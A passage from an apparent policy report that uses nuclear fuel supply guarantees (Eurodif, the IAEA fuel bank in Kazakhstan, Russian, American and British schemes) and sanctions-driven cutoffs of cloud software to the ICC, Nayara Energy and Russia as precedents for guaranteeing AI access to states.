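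In 1974 the shah's government lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant. In return, Iran was to have the right to buy 10 per cent of the plant's output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977. Arms Control Today describes this payment as an advance for enrichment services, whereas Yudin says it bought the 10 per cent shareholding.

Eurodif began operating in 1979, the year of the Islamic Revolution. It never delivered fuel to Iran, but in 1979 this was Iran's choice. Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at first, and the new government cancelled the agreement, stopped paying and asked for its loan back. French companies claimed compensation for the cancelled orders. They tried to seize the loan repayments that France owed Iran, according to *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others (2021)*, an online summary of a 1989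 ruling.

The two countries settled at the end of 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. By then Iran had changed its mind and wanted uranium under the old contract, but France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran still indirectly owned 10 per cent of Eurodif through its 40 per cent stake in Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that held 25 per cent of Eurodif. *Statement by French Ministry of Foreign Affairs Spokesperson on Iran's Position* says that under the 1991 agreements this indirect share gave Iran no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Sofidif could sit on Eurodif's supervisory board and pass on dividends.

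Iran's stake in Eurodif turned out to be only a financial investment. Eurodif operated solely under French law, so Iran could not make the plant deliver if the French government objected. Urenco, Eurodif's European rival, rests instead on an international agreement among its three member states.

A West German company was building two reactors at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, under a 1976 contract, and Iran had paid about $3 billion. After the revolution Iran withheld further payment and work stopped early in 1979, with one reactor substantially complete and the other about half built, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*. Iraqi air strikes damaged the site between 1984 and 1988, and the German builders did not return after the war. Russia took over under a 1995 contract, supplied the fuel, and connected the first reactor to the grid in 2011. France had kept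 the components for two other reactors that Iran had ordered and cancelled, and used them in a French power station that opened in 1985.

The Tehran Research Reactor, a small American machine from 1967 that produces medical isotopes, is a clearer case of a cutoff. The United States stopped supplying its fuel after the revolution. Argentina agreed in 1987 to convert the reactor to uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent, and in 1993 delivered enough to last many years. When that fuel began to run low in 2009, Iran asked the IAEA to help it buy more. France, Russia and the United States offered finished fuel if Iran first sent most of its low-enriched uranium abroad. Iran wanted a simultaneous exchange on its own soil, to avoid the risk of handing over the uranium and receiving nothing. The talks failed, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent itself. Reaching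 that level takes most of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium.

### Did distrust drive Iran to enrich?

Iranian officials have used Eurodif to argue that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that Iran must therefore make its own fuel. The argument came up in the mid-2000s, when Russia proposed that Iran give up enrichment at home and join a venture to enrich uranium in Russia. The proposal looked to Iran much like Eurodif in a different country.

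Some evidence suggests that Iran's distrust was real. Iran had paid large sums and received no uranium, and the United States had cut off supplies to its research reactor. In 2009 Iran insisted on exchanging its uranium for fuel simultaneously, as a buyer would if it feared losing both. Yudin points out that fuel makes up only a few per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so a country might reasonably pay extra to make its own. The high cost of a small enrichment plant therefore does not show that Iran's stated reason was false.

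The dates fit the argument less well. Iran obtained its first centrifuge designs in 1987 from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, four years before France refused to deliver. Iran could not have been reacting to that refusal, though it could have been reacting to the broader hostility of the 1980s. Iran's own decisions had also done much to end the original contracts.

Iran kept the enrichment programme secret as well. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser, 2009) dates its discovery by other governments to 2002 and Iran's declaration of it to the IAEA to 2003. A country might hide even a peaceful plant if it expects others to obstruct it. But in 2015 the IAEA concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive, and fear of losing reactor fuel cannot explain that.

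Enriching uranium at home would also have solved only part of Iran's problem at Bushehr. A reactor needs finished fuel assemblies, and their design usually belongs to the company that built the reactor. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, raised this problem in a 2009 statement, reprinted by Yudin, about plans to guarantee supplies of low-enriched uranium. The same problem applies to uranium that Iran enriched itself. Bushehr would still have depended on Russia unless Iran learned to make assemblies that were safe to use there.

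Distrust probably helped to sustain Iran's programme and to justify it at home and abroad, but it was not the whole motive. A more dependable offer of fuel would have removed Iran's best public argument without necessarily changing its plans. Yudin expects multilateral supply to help expose a state that wants enrichment for weapons, but not to dissuade it. An AI supplier could have the same problem with a recipient that insists on training its own models. The recipient might fear a cutoff, or it might want the capability for other reasons and cite that fear as a convenient justification.

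### What recipients wanted afterwards

The cutoffs did not lead most countries to build enrichment plants. High costs and a slump in the nuclear market deterred many, according to *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Nikitin, Andrews and Holt, 2011). Glaser found that by 2009 most customers were content with the market, and about 80 per cent of the world's nuclear electricity came from countries that had their own enrichment plants or belonged to a consortium. These countries did not need a supply guarantee. Yudin thinks guarantees may be least convincing to states without strong political ties to any supplier, which are also the states with most reason to want them.

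Yudin's study collects the objections of these non-supplier states. They feared that a supplier might interrupt deliveries for reasons unrelated to proliferation or the market. They also worried that suppliers could form a cartel, since four companies sold about 97 per cent of the world's enrichment. They suspected that talk of non-proliferation was a way to keep advanced technology limited to the countries that already had it.

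The closest nuclear equivalent to the AI bargain was President George W. Bush's February 2004 proposal that the leading exporters guarantee fuel at reasonable cost to states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Non-supplier states objected that this would take away a right the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised them, and some exporters also opposed the plan. By 2010, only one of the active proposals that Yudin reviews would still have had recipients give up enrichment. The others, including the plan for an international fuel bank, offered backup supplies in the hope that recipients would see less reason to build their own plants. An AI guarantee that requires a state to stop training frontier models would be closer to the Bush proposal than to these, although no treaty gives states a comparable right to develop AI.

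Recipients also had reason to care about which cutoffs a guarantee would cover. Most of the proposals would have covered only political interruptions. They left commercial ones for the market to correct and treated those that responded to a proliferation concern as legitimate. Yudin counts only two political disruptions in the history of the fuel trade, the American postponement of 1974 and Eurodif. That seems too few, since it leaves out the Canadian embargo and the refusal to fuel Tarapur. But the suppliers could have described both as non-proliferation measures, in which case a guarantee against political cutoffs would not have protected India, West Germany or Japan. The Group of 77 added that a supplier could easily blame a cutoff on a technical or commercial problem, and might then try to block the backup supply within the IAEA.

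The slow fuel cycle itself gave customers some protection against a cutoff. Tarapur's operators could stretch their remaining fuel by running the reactors at lower power, so the plant was still generating electricity when the French fuel arrived.

In 2008 India signed a new nuclear agreement with the United States. According to *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (Chellaney, 2010), Washington kept the right to end cooperation but gave political assurances that it would do so only in extraordinary circumstances. Chellaney recalls that an earlier American cutoff left Tarapur "high and dry", but dates it to the mid-1970s, when fuel was still arriving. The United States also undertook to support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to guard against disruption over the lifetime of India's reactors, a commitment missing from the 1963 agreement.

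## The international nuclear fuel bank

The reserve that the United States agreed to support in 2008 protects only India. For other countries, the IAEA keeps a fuel bank, a stock of low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel in a warehouse in eastern Kazakhstan. A member state that has lost its supply and can't find another may apply to buy from it. An international official decides whether to sell under published rules, whereas in the 1970s the governments that sold nuclear fuel also decided when to stop selling it.

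### Thirteen years from offer to stockpile

The IAEA first tried to assure nuclear supply by getting states to agree on principles. In 1980 its Board of Governors set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply, which agreed to try to reach decisions by consensus, according to a United Nations conference paper. Exporters wanted to keep their non-proliferation conditions, while importers wanted to stop them from adding new ones after a sale. Seeking consensus allowed either side to block the other, and the talks ended in 1987 without a settlement.

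Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, revived the question in 2003, and about a dozen proposals followed. One came in September 2006 from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, which offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett, provided that governments contributed another $100 million and the Board approved the bank. According to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank*, Buffett wanted governments to show tangible support. He also set a two-year deadline, which he extended three times. The United States pledged about half of the $100 million, and the European Union, Kuwait, Norway and the United Arab Emirates pledged the rest. The Board approved the bank on 3 December 2010.

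Only Kazakhstan offered to host the bank. Rauf (2015), who coordinated the IAEA's work on the bank until 2012, says the negotiations took nearly three and a half years because both sides lacked experience and the IAEA made heavy demands. Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed an agreement in August 2015. Kazakhstan provides a warehouse at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen for one euro a year. The French company Orano delivered 32 cylinders of low-enriched uranium in October 2019, and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom delivered the last 28 that December.

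### From request to delivery

A state can apply to the bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of low-enriched uranium (LEU) to a nuclear power plant. Under the IAEA's published criteria, it must also be unable to get LEU on the commercial market, from another government or by any other means. A state that could still buy fuel at a very high price would presumably not qualify.

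The applicant must then meet three safeguards conditions. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which requires the full inspection that India refused. The IAEA's latest annual safeguards report must have concluded that the state diverted no declared nuclear material. And the Board must not be considering any issue about safeguards in that state.

The director general decides whether the request meets these criteria, and keeps the Board informed but doesn't need its vote. The IAEA had already adopted this procedure for a Russian reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia. In a 2011 collection that Yudin edited, Anton Khlopkov explains that the procedure avoids a vote because the Board might include the states that had suspended supplies for political reasons, and they could try to block the replacement fuel too.

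Next, the applicant signs a supply agreement, under which it may use the LEU only to make fuel for a power reactor and can't enrich the material further, reprocess it or pass it on without the IAEA's consent. Rauf considers these conditions stricter than any national export controls. Before the uranium leaves, the state must also pay the full cost of restocking the bank. If LEU has become scarce, that could be well above what the IAEA originally paid. A state under financial sanctions might have trouble paying.

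The Ulba plant then prepares the cylinders and sends them by train. According to Rauf, the recipient takes ownership at the plant and is responsible for transport from there. The host agreement, whose text appears in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016), requires the IAEA to give Kazakhstan at least 90 days' notice of what it will export and at least 30 days' notice of the route. The journey may take weeks. Orano's cylinders took more than four weeks to travel from France to Oskemen by truck, ship and train, as Jawerth reports in *Fully Stocked and Operational*.

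Even then, the recipient can't load the material into a reactor. The bank stores uranium as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that enrichment plants use, and a commercial factory first has to turn it into fuel assemblies. The whole process could easily take most of a year, so a power station would need to apply well before its next refuelling.

### Where politics can still enter

The Board does not vote on individual withdrawals, but it can block one by taking up a safeguards issue. A state is ineligible while the issue is under consideration, even if the Board later finds no violation. Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, thinks the criteria are largely objective because a majority of the Board could reject a spurious accusation. But a majority could also leave a doubtful accusation unresolved. A supplier that stopped deliveries because it suspected a customer of cheating would probably raise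 the same suspicion at the Board. The customer could then lose access to both its supplier and the fuel bank because of the same unproven accusation.

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, feared that the rules would make too many states eligible for the fuel bank. In *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* (2009), he pointed out that under a draft of the rules, a state could correctly receive a finding of "no diversion of declared nuclear material" while inspectors were still investigating material it had never declared. He wanted the IAEA to confirm that it had seen no sign of such material. The Board didn't adopt this test.

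Goldschmidt also doubted that a director general could judge why a supply had failed. The draft would have excluded disruptions with technical or commercial causes, but the IAEA doesn't see fuel contracts, and arbitrators can take months or years to decide who broke one. The current criteria refer to exceptional circumstances and no longer explicitly exclude commercial causes. The director general therefore doesn't have to interpret contracts, but has more discretion.

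Some supplier states also proposed that the IAEA obtain their consent before passing on uranium they had sold to the bank. The IAEA's staff objected that this would defeat the bank's purpose, since a government that had refused to supply a customer directly could also stop the bank from supplying it. They insisted on buying only LEU without such conditions. The model supply agreement still mentions the IAEA's obligations to the states where the uranium originated or was processed. According to Rauf, an internal IAEA note of 2012 interprets this as adding nothing to the agency's own rules. No supplier has yet had occasion to dispute that interpretation.

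The uranium also has to get out of Kazakhstan, which is landlocked. The host agreement protects the IAEA's property from seizure and exempts it from export bans. Russia and China have signed transit agreements, and Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, must ensure that shipments cross Russian territory safely and on time. These commitments are legally binding, but the IAEA would have difficulty enforcing them against a government that chose to block a shipment. The host agreement entered into force on 31 January 2017, and its first ten-year term is about to expire. It renews automatically unless one side ends it.

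### What the stock would cover

The bank's 90 tonnes would typically fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt light water reactor, the most common type, or refuel it three times. Such a reactor usually replaces part of its fuel every 12 to 18 months, so if it was already running when its supply stopped, three reloads would keep it going for roughly three to four and a half years. A country starting up its first reactor would use the entire stock at once.

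The bank would provide only brief relief to a country with many reactors. Ukraine had 15 when Khlopkov was writing. If each needed one reload a year, the bank's three reloads would cover about ten weeks of the country's needs. If four small customers each needed a reload at the same time, the bank could supply three, and the fourth would have to wait until the IAEA had restocked.

The bank is small partly because the IAEA promised that it would not distort the commercial market. According to Rauf, the market produces more than 380 reloads a year, so the bank holds less than 1 per cent of annual supply.

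An IAEA overview describes the stock as 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, but JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, describes it as 90 tonnes of uranium. Uranium makes up only about 68 per cent of the compound's weight, so the two descriptions imply different amounts. The number of cylinders supports JAEA's figure. A standard cylinder holds up to 2.28 tonnes of hexafluoride, so 60 full ones contain about 137 tonnes, of which 92 tonnes is uranium.

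### The Russian, American and British schemes

Russia opened its reserve at Angarsk in December 2010, nine years before the IAEA's bank had any uranium. Russia owns the stock and pays for its upkeep. The reserve contains 120 tonnes of hexafluoride, or about 81 tonnes of uranium, slightly less than the IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan. Harvey described the IAEA's bank as roughly half the size of the Russian one, but he was writing in 2011, before the IAEA settled on 90 tonnes.

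The director general can order a release from Angarsk without asking the Board or Russia. Russia then carries the LEU to the port of St Petersburg, where the IAEA takes ownership and immediately transfers it to the customer. The customer depends on Russia to issue the export licence. The agreement obliges Russia to issue it in good time, so Russia has no legal veto, but it could break the agreement and keep the uranium. Ukraine acquired a 10 per cent stake in the international enrichment centre that stores the reserve in October 2010, less than four years before Russia annexed Crimea.

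The US Department of Energy owns the American Assured Fuel Supply, about 230 tonnes of LEU made by diluting surplus weapons uranium. The energy secretary announced it in 2005, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2011). Congress later recommended letting American interests buy from it too, so foreign customers might have to compete with American ones in a shortage. The US government decides whether to sell, and any export needs a licence under the law that stopped most of Tarapur's fuel.

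Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance relies on an agreement rather than a stockpile. The supplier's government, the customer's government and the IAEA sign it to protect an existing commercial contract. The supplier's government promises not to interrupt deliveries, and the IAEA confirms that the customer meets its safeguards obligations. Harvey acknowledges that no court could punish a government for breaking this promise. He expects publicity to provide some restraint, because a supplier that refused fuel after the IAEA had cleared the customer would appear to be acting for political reasons.

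However, the exceptions are broad. The model agreement in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011) lets the supplier revoke an export licence when its international obligations or its published export standards require it. These standards include domestic legislation, according to a footnote, and the agreement doesn't require the legislation to exist already when the parties sign. A new statute like the American one of 1978 could therefore end supply without breaching the assurance. The supplier could also demand the return of LEU it had already delivered. Each agreement lasts three years at most, much less than the life of a reactor.

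| Scheme | Owner | Size | Trigger | Who could stop supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA fuel bank | IAEA | About 90 tonnes of uranium | Exceptional disruption and no other source | The director general, under the criteria; the Board, by taking up a safeguards issue; Kazakhstan or a transit state, by breaking its agreement |
| Angarsk reserve | Russia, until delivery | About 81 tonnes of uranium | Disruption without a technical or commercial cause | The director general or the Board, as above; Russia, by breaking its agreement |
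| American Assured Fuel Supply | US Department of Energy | About 230 tonnes of LEU | Disruption of supply | The US government |
| Nuclear Fuel Assurance | No separate stock | Whatever the contract covers | None, since it protects a contract already in force | The supplier's government, under its exceptions; the IAEA, if it cannot confirm eligibility |

### Why importers objected

Many of the states the bank was supposed to help distrusted it. They feared, as they had over President Bush's 2004 plan, that guaranteed fuel would be a first step towards losing their right to enrich uranium under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At the treaty's 2010 review conference, the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing countries, rejected attempts to use the "alleged 'sensitivity'" of peaceful activities, most obviously enrichment, as a reason to discourage them.

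They had grounds for this fear, because several early proposals were conditional on customers forgoing enrichment. NTI's 2006 offer was for countries that had chosen to rely on foreign fuel and had no enrichment plants. Russia's draft agreement for the enrichment centre at Angarsk contained a similar condition. This was a poor exchange for the customer, which would have given up a long-term option in return for emergency access to a stock that could run one large reactor for a few years.

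Khlopkov lists Argentina, Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Ukraine among the countries that refused to give up the option of enrichment. Russia could hardly ignore Kazakhstan, its founding partner in the centre, so it removed the condition shortly before they signed in May 2007. By March 2009, NTI had also dropped the condition in its co-founder's original wording. *International nuclear fuel bank reaches needed amount in contributions to move forward* (Digges, 2009) reports that NTI's president, Charles Curtis, confirmed that countries would not have to set aside their enrichment programmes.

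Supporters of the bank also had a reason to give way, because a strict condition would have kept out the undecided countries they most wanted to dissuade from enriching uranium. Harvey argues that this let the two sides agree on minimal rules, though for different reasons.

Despite the concession, eight members opposed Angarsk and three abstained when the Board voted on it in November 2009. In Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*, a diplomat in Vienna says the opponents feared for their treaty rights. A year later the Board approved the IAEA's own bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. The change was smaller than those totals suggest, because none of the eight earlier opponents voted in favour. The country-by-country table in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* shows that Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and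 the other three had left the Board.

Eligibility was also disputed. Britain originally wanted customers to accept the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. Harvey thinks Britain dropped this because countries such as Egypt refused to be pressured into signing, and because neither fuel bank required it. Goldschmidt would have preferred to make the protocol a condition of supply.

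Critics also objected, as the Group of 77 had in 2009, that the bank provided no finished fuel, and some of the bank's supporters agreed. But reactors use many designs of fuel assembly, and the IAEA would have needed a separate stock for each, whereas LEU can be used to make most of them. Rauf told NTI that enrichment came first because it carried the greater proliferation risk, and that the IAEA could take only "one bite at a time".

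A state can draw on the bank and still build its own enrichment plant. Unlike most AI access guarantees, the bank reassures states about supply without requiring restraint in return.

### Iran and a shared enrichment plant

Sam Nunn, NTI's co-chairman, argued in 2014 that the bank could support a nuclear agreement with Iran. A year later, Rauf suggested that Iran donate its surplus LEU to the bank, or sell it at a discount, as a sign of good faith. Neither proposal would make Iran eligible to buy from the bank while its safeguards dispute remains open. In November 2025, the Board asked the director general to report on Iran before each of its quarterly meetings (IAEA 2026).

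The American-Iranian talks of spring 2025 raised a different idea, a consortium in which Iran and neighbouring states would enrich uranium together for their power stations. Unlike the bank, it would supply fuel routinely, and its members would own a share of the business. It could also have let Iran accept limits on enrichment without abandoning it altogether.

The negotiators disagreed about where the plant should be. Iran insisted on enriching at home, and the United States wanted enrichment on Iranian soil to end. Joint ownership wouldn't stop a foreign host from withholding deliveries to Iran, much as France had refused Iran's claim on Eurodif. Nor would it stop the Iranian government from expelling its partners and keeping the equipment if the plant were in Iran. The talks broke off when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025.

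### Why nobody has used the bank

No country appears to have drawn on the bank. In August 2024 the Ulba plant said that nobody had requested uranium since the bank opened in 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). The Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025) describes an IAEA visit in September 2025 to review safety and security at the site.

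NTI doesn't consider this a failure. It wanted to give countries enough confidence in the market to do without their own enrichment, and a country with that confidence might never need the bank. Laura Holgate, who worked on the proposal at NTI, said that "no one loses if the LEU is not used". The original $150 million should cover operating costs until 2036, and is small compared with the cost of an enrichment plant.

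The fact that the bank has gone unused doesn't show that it works, because a bank that had influenced nobody would also go unused. Better evidence would be a government that dropped plans to enrich uranium because of the bank. The United Arab Emirates comes closest, since it has ruled out enrichment and helped to pay for the bank. But it ruled out enrichment years before the bank held any uranium, and it relies on the commercial market for fuel.

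John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, doubted that the bank was needed. He told World Nuclear News, in *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* (2010), that nobody had described a case in which governments would deny fuel to a country that was meeting its commitments, and the country would then seek it from the same governments through the IAEA. This objection is a little too strong, because one supplier may have a quarrel that others don't share, and the bank already owns its uranium. But if other suppliers are willing to sell, the country can probably buy from them directly, in which case it doesn't qualify for the bank.

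The bank would also have been little help in the disputes that made importers nervous. India would have failed the safeguards test in the Tarapur dispute, and Iran had no working power reactor when France refused its claim on Eurodif. Canada's European customers might have qualified in 1977, but one reactor's worth of fuel would have met little of their combined need.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a more recent test. Several European utilities with Russian-designed reactors wanted to stop depending on Russian fuel, so they turned to Western manufacturers for compatible assemblies. The bank doesn't stock assemblies, and the utilities needed time and a qualified factory more than they needed low-enriched uranium.

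On this evidence, the market explains the lack of withdrawals better than the bank's success as insurance does. The bank's 90 tonnes could still help a country with one or two reactors and a clean safeguards record if several suppliers refused to sell to it at the same time, but no such country has needed them so far.

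## Software and cloud services cut off under sanctions

When a government puts a customer on a sanctions list, a cloud software provider can close the customer's account the same day. Users of cloud software therefore rarely have as long to replace a supplier as a power station, which has months.

In 2025, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) and Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, lost Microsoft services after governments sanctioned them. Microsoft is an American company, but it cut off Nayara because of European sanctions.

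### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court (ICC), in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. President Trump responded in February 2025 with an executive order that imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) reports that the order threatened fines and prison for anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support". *Artificial Sanctions* (Opinio Juris, 2025) warned, also in February, that Microsoft, a key technology partner of the court, risked severe penalties.

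In May, ICC staff told Quell that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Khan had also lost access to his bank accounts in Britain, his home country.

In a statement to Danish media that month, Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and had never suspended its services to the ICC. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Neither statement contradicts the staff, who had not alleged that Microsoft cut off the court, and neither makes clear who disconnected Khan. Satariano and Smialek (2025) then reported that Microsoft had suspended Khan's account in consultation with the court.

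In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that disconnecting Khan was "the ICC's decision", according to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). When one MP objected that Khan had no reason to stop using his own account, Milward answered that the ICC can switch its users on and off, just as Parliament's IT department can. His evidence contains the clearest claim that the court made the decision, but Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in it and asked for the record to be corrected, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary of a report in The Register.

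It may not matter much to a recipient of AI services who disabled the account. If Microsoft believed that it could not lawfully serve Khan, the court could either disconnect him or risk losing service for its other 900 or so staff. A customer that disconnects its own user can at least copy the data first, but it is still carrying out another government's order.

Two weeks before Quell's report, Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend operations in Europe (Fortune, 2025). Sanctions on one person are not such an order, and Lawfare calls the Khan case "an ambiguous precedent" for a government-ordered cutoff of cloud services.

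### From one official to the whole court

The United States sanctioned four ICC judges in June 2025, and Microsoft said it had left their email accounts open. The company told Satariano and Smialek that it had changed its policy since Khan's disconnection. If leaving the judges' accounts open was lawful, disconnecting Khan may have gone further than the law required.

Other companies were stricter. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge sanctioned that August, told Le Monde that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026) reports that a year later the United States sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer. Three judges are suing the US government to overturn the sanctions, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court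 sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

The ICC began preparing for a wider cutoff in 2025. Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* reported that the court would replace its Microsoft software with openDesk, an open-source office suite from a company the German government owns. An organisation can run openDesk on its own servers, so no foreign provider can close its accounts. The move was slow. In September 2026, the scholar Benjamin Thorne told Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions*, how the court was still dealing with its need to leave American technology. Thorne thought Washington might see the ICC as an "institutional pilot", presumably for similar measures against other bodies.

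On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself. *'Piece by piece'* (Lee and Quell, 2026) reports that the US government gave American companies six months to end their business with the court. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the ban would cripple the court's ability to act against the United States.

The same day, the US Treasury issued four general licences, which are standing exceptions that anyone who meets their terms can use. One covers "Telecommunications and Enterprise Software", according to *October 9, 2026* (2026) on the specialist blog Mr. Sanctions, which reproduces the titles. This licence lets American IT companies continue to supply, develop and maintain business software for the court, and has no end date, according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state agency, but it was relaying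 a Dutch newspaper, and the licence's title fits its account.

The Treasury can amend or revoke a licence at any time, even one with no end date. The court may therefore keep its American software for years, but only as long as a government that wants to dismantle the court allows it.

The State Department told the Dutch newspaper that sanctions often include exemptions when these serve American economic and security interests. One such interest may be the software companies' reputation abroad. As Milward told the MPs, a company that willingly cut off its customers "would not have a business for very long".

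The court's European supporters have few ways to protect it. The EU has a "blocking statute" that can forbid European companies from complying with foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option", and according to Lee and Quell the Netherlands had discussed with the European Commission how to use it quickly. The statute could help court staff whose European banks closed their accounts, but it would not exempt an American parent company from American law.

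### Nayara Energy

The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025 as part of its measures against Russia over the war in Ukraine. Nayara has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity and about 7 per cent of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49 per cent of Nayara. India recognises only United Nations sanctions, so the EU's sanctions had no force under Indian law.

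Ten days later, Nayara announced that Microsoft had abruptly suspended services to the company. Nayara could not reach its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Employees lost Outlook and Teams. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that Nayara turned to an Indian email provider. Nayara also sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension and that Microsoft had acted on a "unilateral interpretation" of the EU's rules.

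Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, just before the hearing, according to The Week's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing* (2025). Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* reports that the court closed the case but let Nayara return if the problem recurred, and told Microsoft to address any further concerns. Nayara described this as a ruling in its favour. Because the services were back, the court had no need to decide whether European sanctions had required the suspension.

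Nayara was still under EU sanctions when Microsoft reconnected it, so either the sanctions had never clearly required the cutoff, or Microsoft had found a lawful way to continue, perhaps by serving Nayara from outside Europe. Microsoft said only that it was in discussions with the EU. The timing suggests the lawsuit helped, though Microsoft may also have worried about its other Indian customers.

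Besides losing email, Nayara had cut its refinery's output because it lacked storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Those problems continued after Microsoft restored the software.

Nayara had two advantages over the ICC. It could sue Microsoft in a country where Microsoft does a lot of business, and the government behind the sanctions was not Microsoft's own. A large recipient state could likewise sue any foreign provider in a country where that provider does a lot of business, but if Washington ordered an American AI company to stop serving the state, the company would be under orders from its own government.

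### How a listing becomes a cutoff

Once the United States lists a person or organisation, American companies must freeze any of its property they hold and report it to the Treasury, as Mr. Sanctions explains in a note on the ICC. They must also stop supplying services unless a licence allows it. The same rules apply to any company in which listed persons together own half or more. A company can face a civil fine even for an accidental violation, and deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

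European sanctions apply to companies incorporated in the EU and to any business done wholly or partly there. Microsoft has European subsidiaries, staff and data centres, so it could plausibly fear that serving Nayara would break EU law if any of them were involved. The EU had listed Nayara by name, so the sanctions applied regardless of the size of Rosneft's stake.

Companies often do more than such rules require, a practice known as over-compliance. American penalties help explain this. In 2025 the maximum civil fine was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A provider that earns $500 a year from an account can expect to lose money by keeping it open if the chance of that fine is above about 0.13 per cent. Cloud contracts commonly let a provider suspend service when it believes the law requires this, so closing an account by mistake usually costs the provider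 much less, and most of the loss falls on the customer.

A government would be a more valuable customer than Nayara, so a provider would have more reason to pay lawyers to find a way to keep serving it. Nayara's size did not prevent the first suspension, but it may have helped shorten it.

Over-compliance also spread beyond software. In early 2025 the American sanctions named only Khan, but two American human rights organisations told Quell they had stopped all work with the ICC, and staff at one no longer answered the court's emails. A lawyer for Eric Iverson, an American prosecutor at the court, said that the investigation into atrocities in Sudan had stopped, although the sanctions were a response to the case against Israel's leaders. An AI provider might likewise react to an order against one ministry by suspending the whole government, especially if it could not tell which users belonged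 to that ministry.

Customers often learn about a cutoff only when it happens. Governments prepare sanctions in secret, because a target with advance notice could move its money. When a new sanctions list comes out, the provider checks it against its customer records and asks its lawyers what to do. Warning a customer before cutting it off could look like helping it evade the sanctions. Outlook Business reported that Nayara had no notice or time to plan a transition. The ICC had more warning, since Microsoft was in contact with it from February 2025 and the United States later set a six-month deadline.

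### Russia and the limits of the evidence

The Khan and Nayara cases are well known because journalists found out about them. Nobody publishes a count of the accounts that providers close quietly, or of the sanctioned customers they continue to serve, so these cases cannot show how likely a cutoff is. They do show that a cutoff can happen without an order naming the service, and that the provider's reading of the law can decide whether it does. Neither customer was a state. A provider might treat a government more carefully, or a supplier state might put more pressure on the provider to comply.

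The withdrawal of Western software from Russia came closer to a cutoff of a whole country. In March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Microsoft suspended all new sales of products and services there (Microsoft, 2023). SAP and Oracle, two of the largest suppliers of business software, also stopped selling in Russia. Customers could generally keep using programs installed on their own computers, though without the usual updates and support, while cloud customers could lose access entirely if the supplier ended the service. In December 2023 the EU banned the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to the Russian government and Russian companies, and gave suppliers until 20 March 2024 to end existing contracts.

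Most recipients of an access guarantee would expect better treatment than Russia received after invading Ukraine, but Russian businesses and public bodies lost suppliers whether or not they had any part in the war. Several companies withdrew before any law required them to, so a promise from their governments not to impose sanctions would not have prevented the first withdrawals.

### AI services withheld by region and ownership

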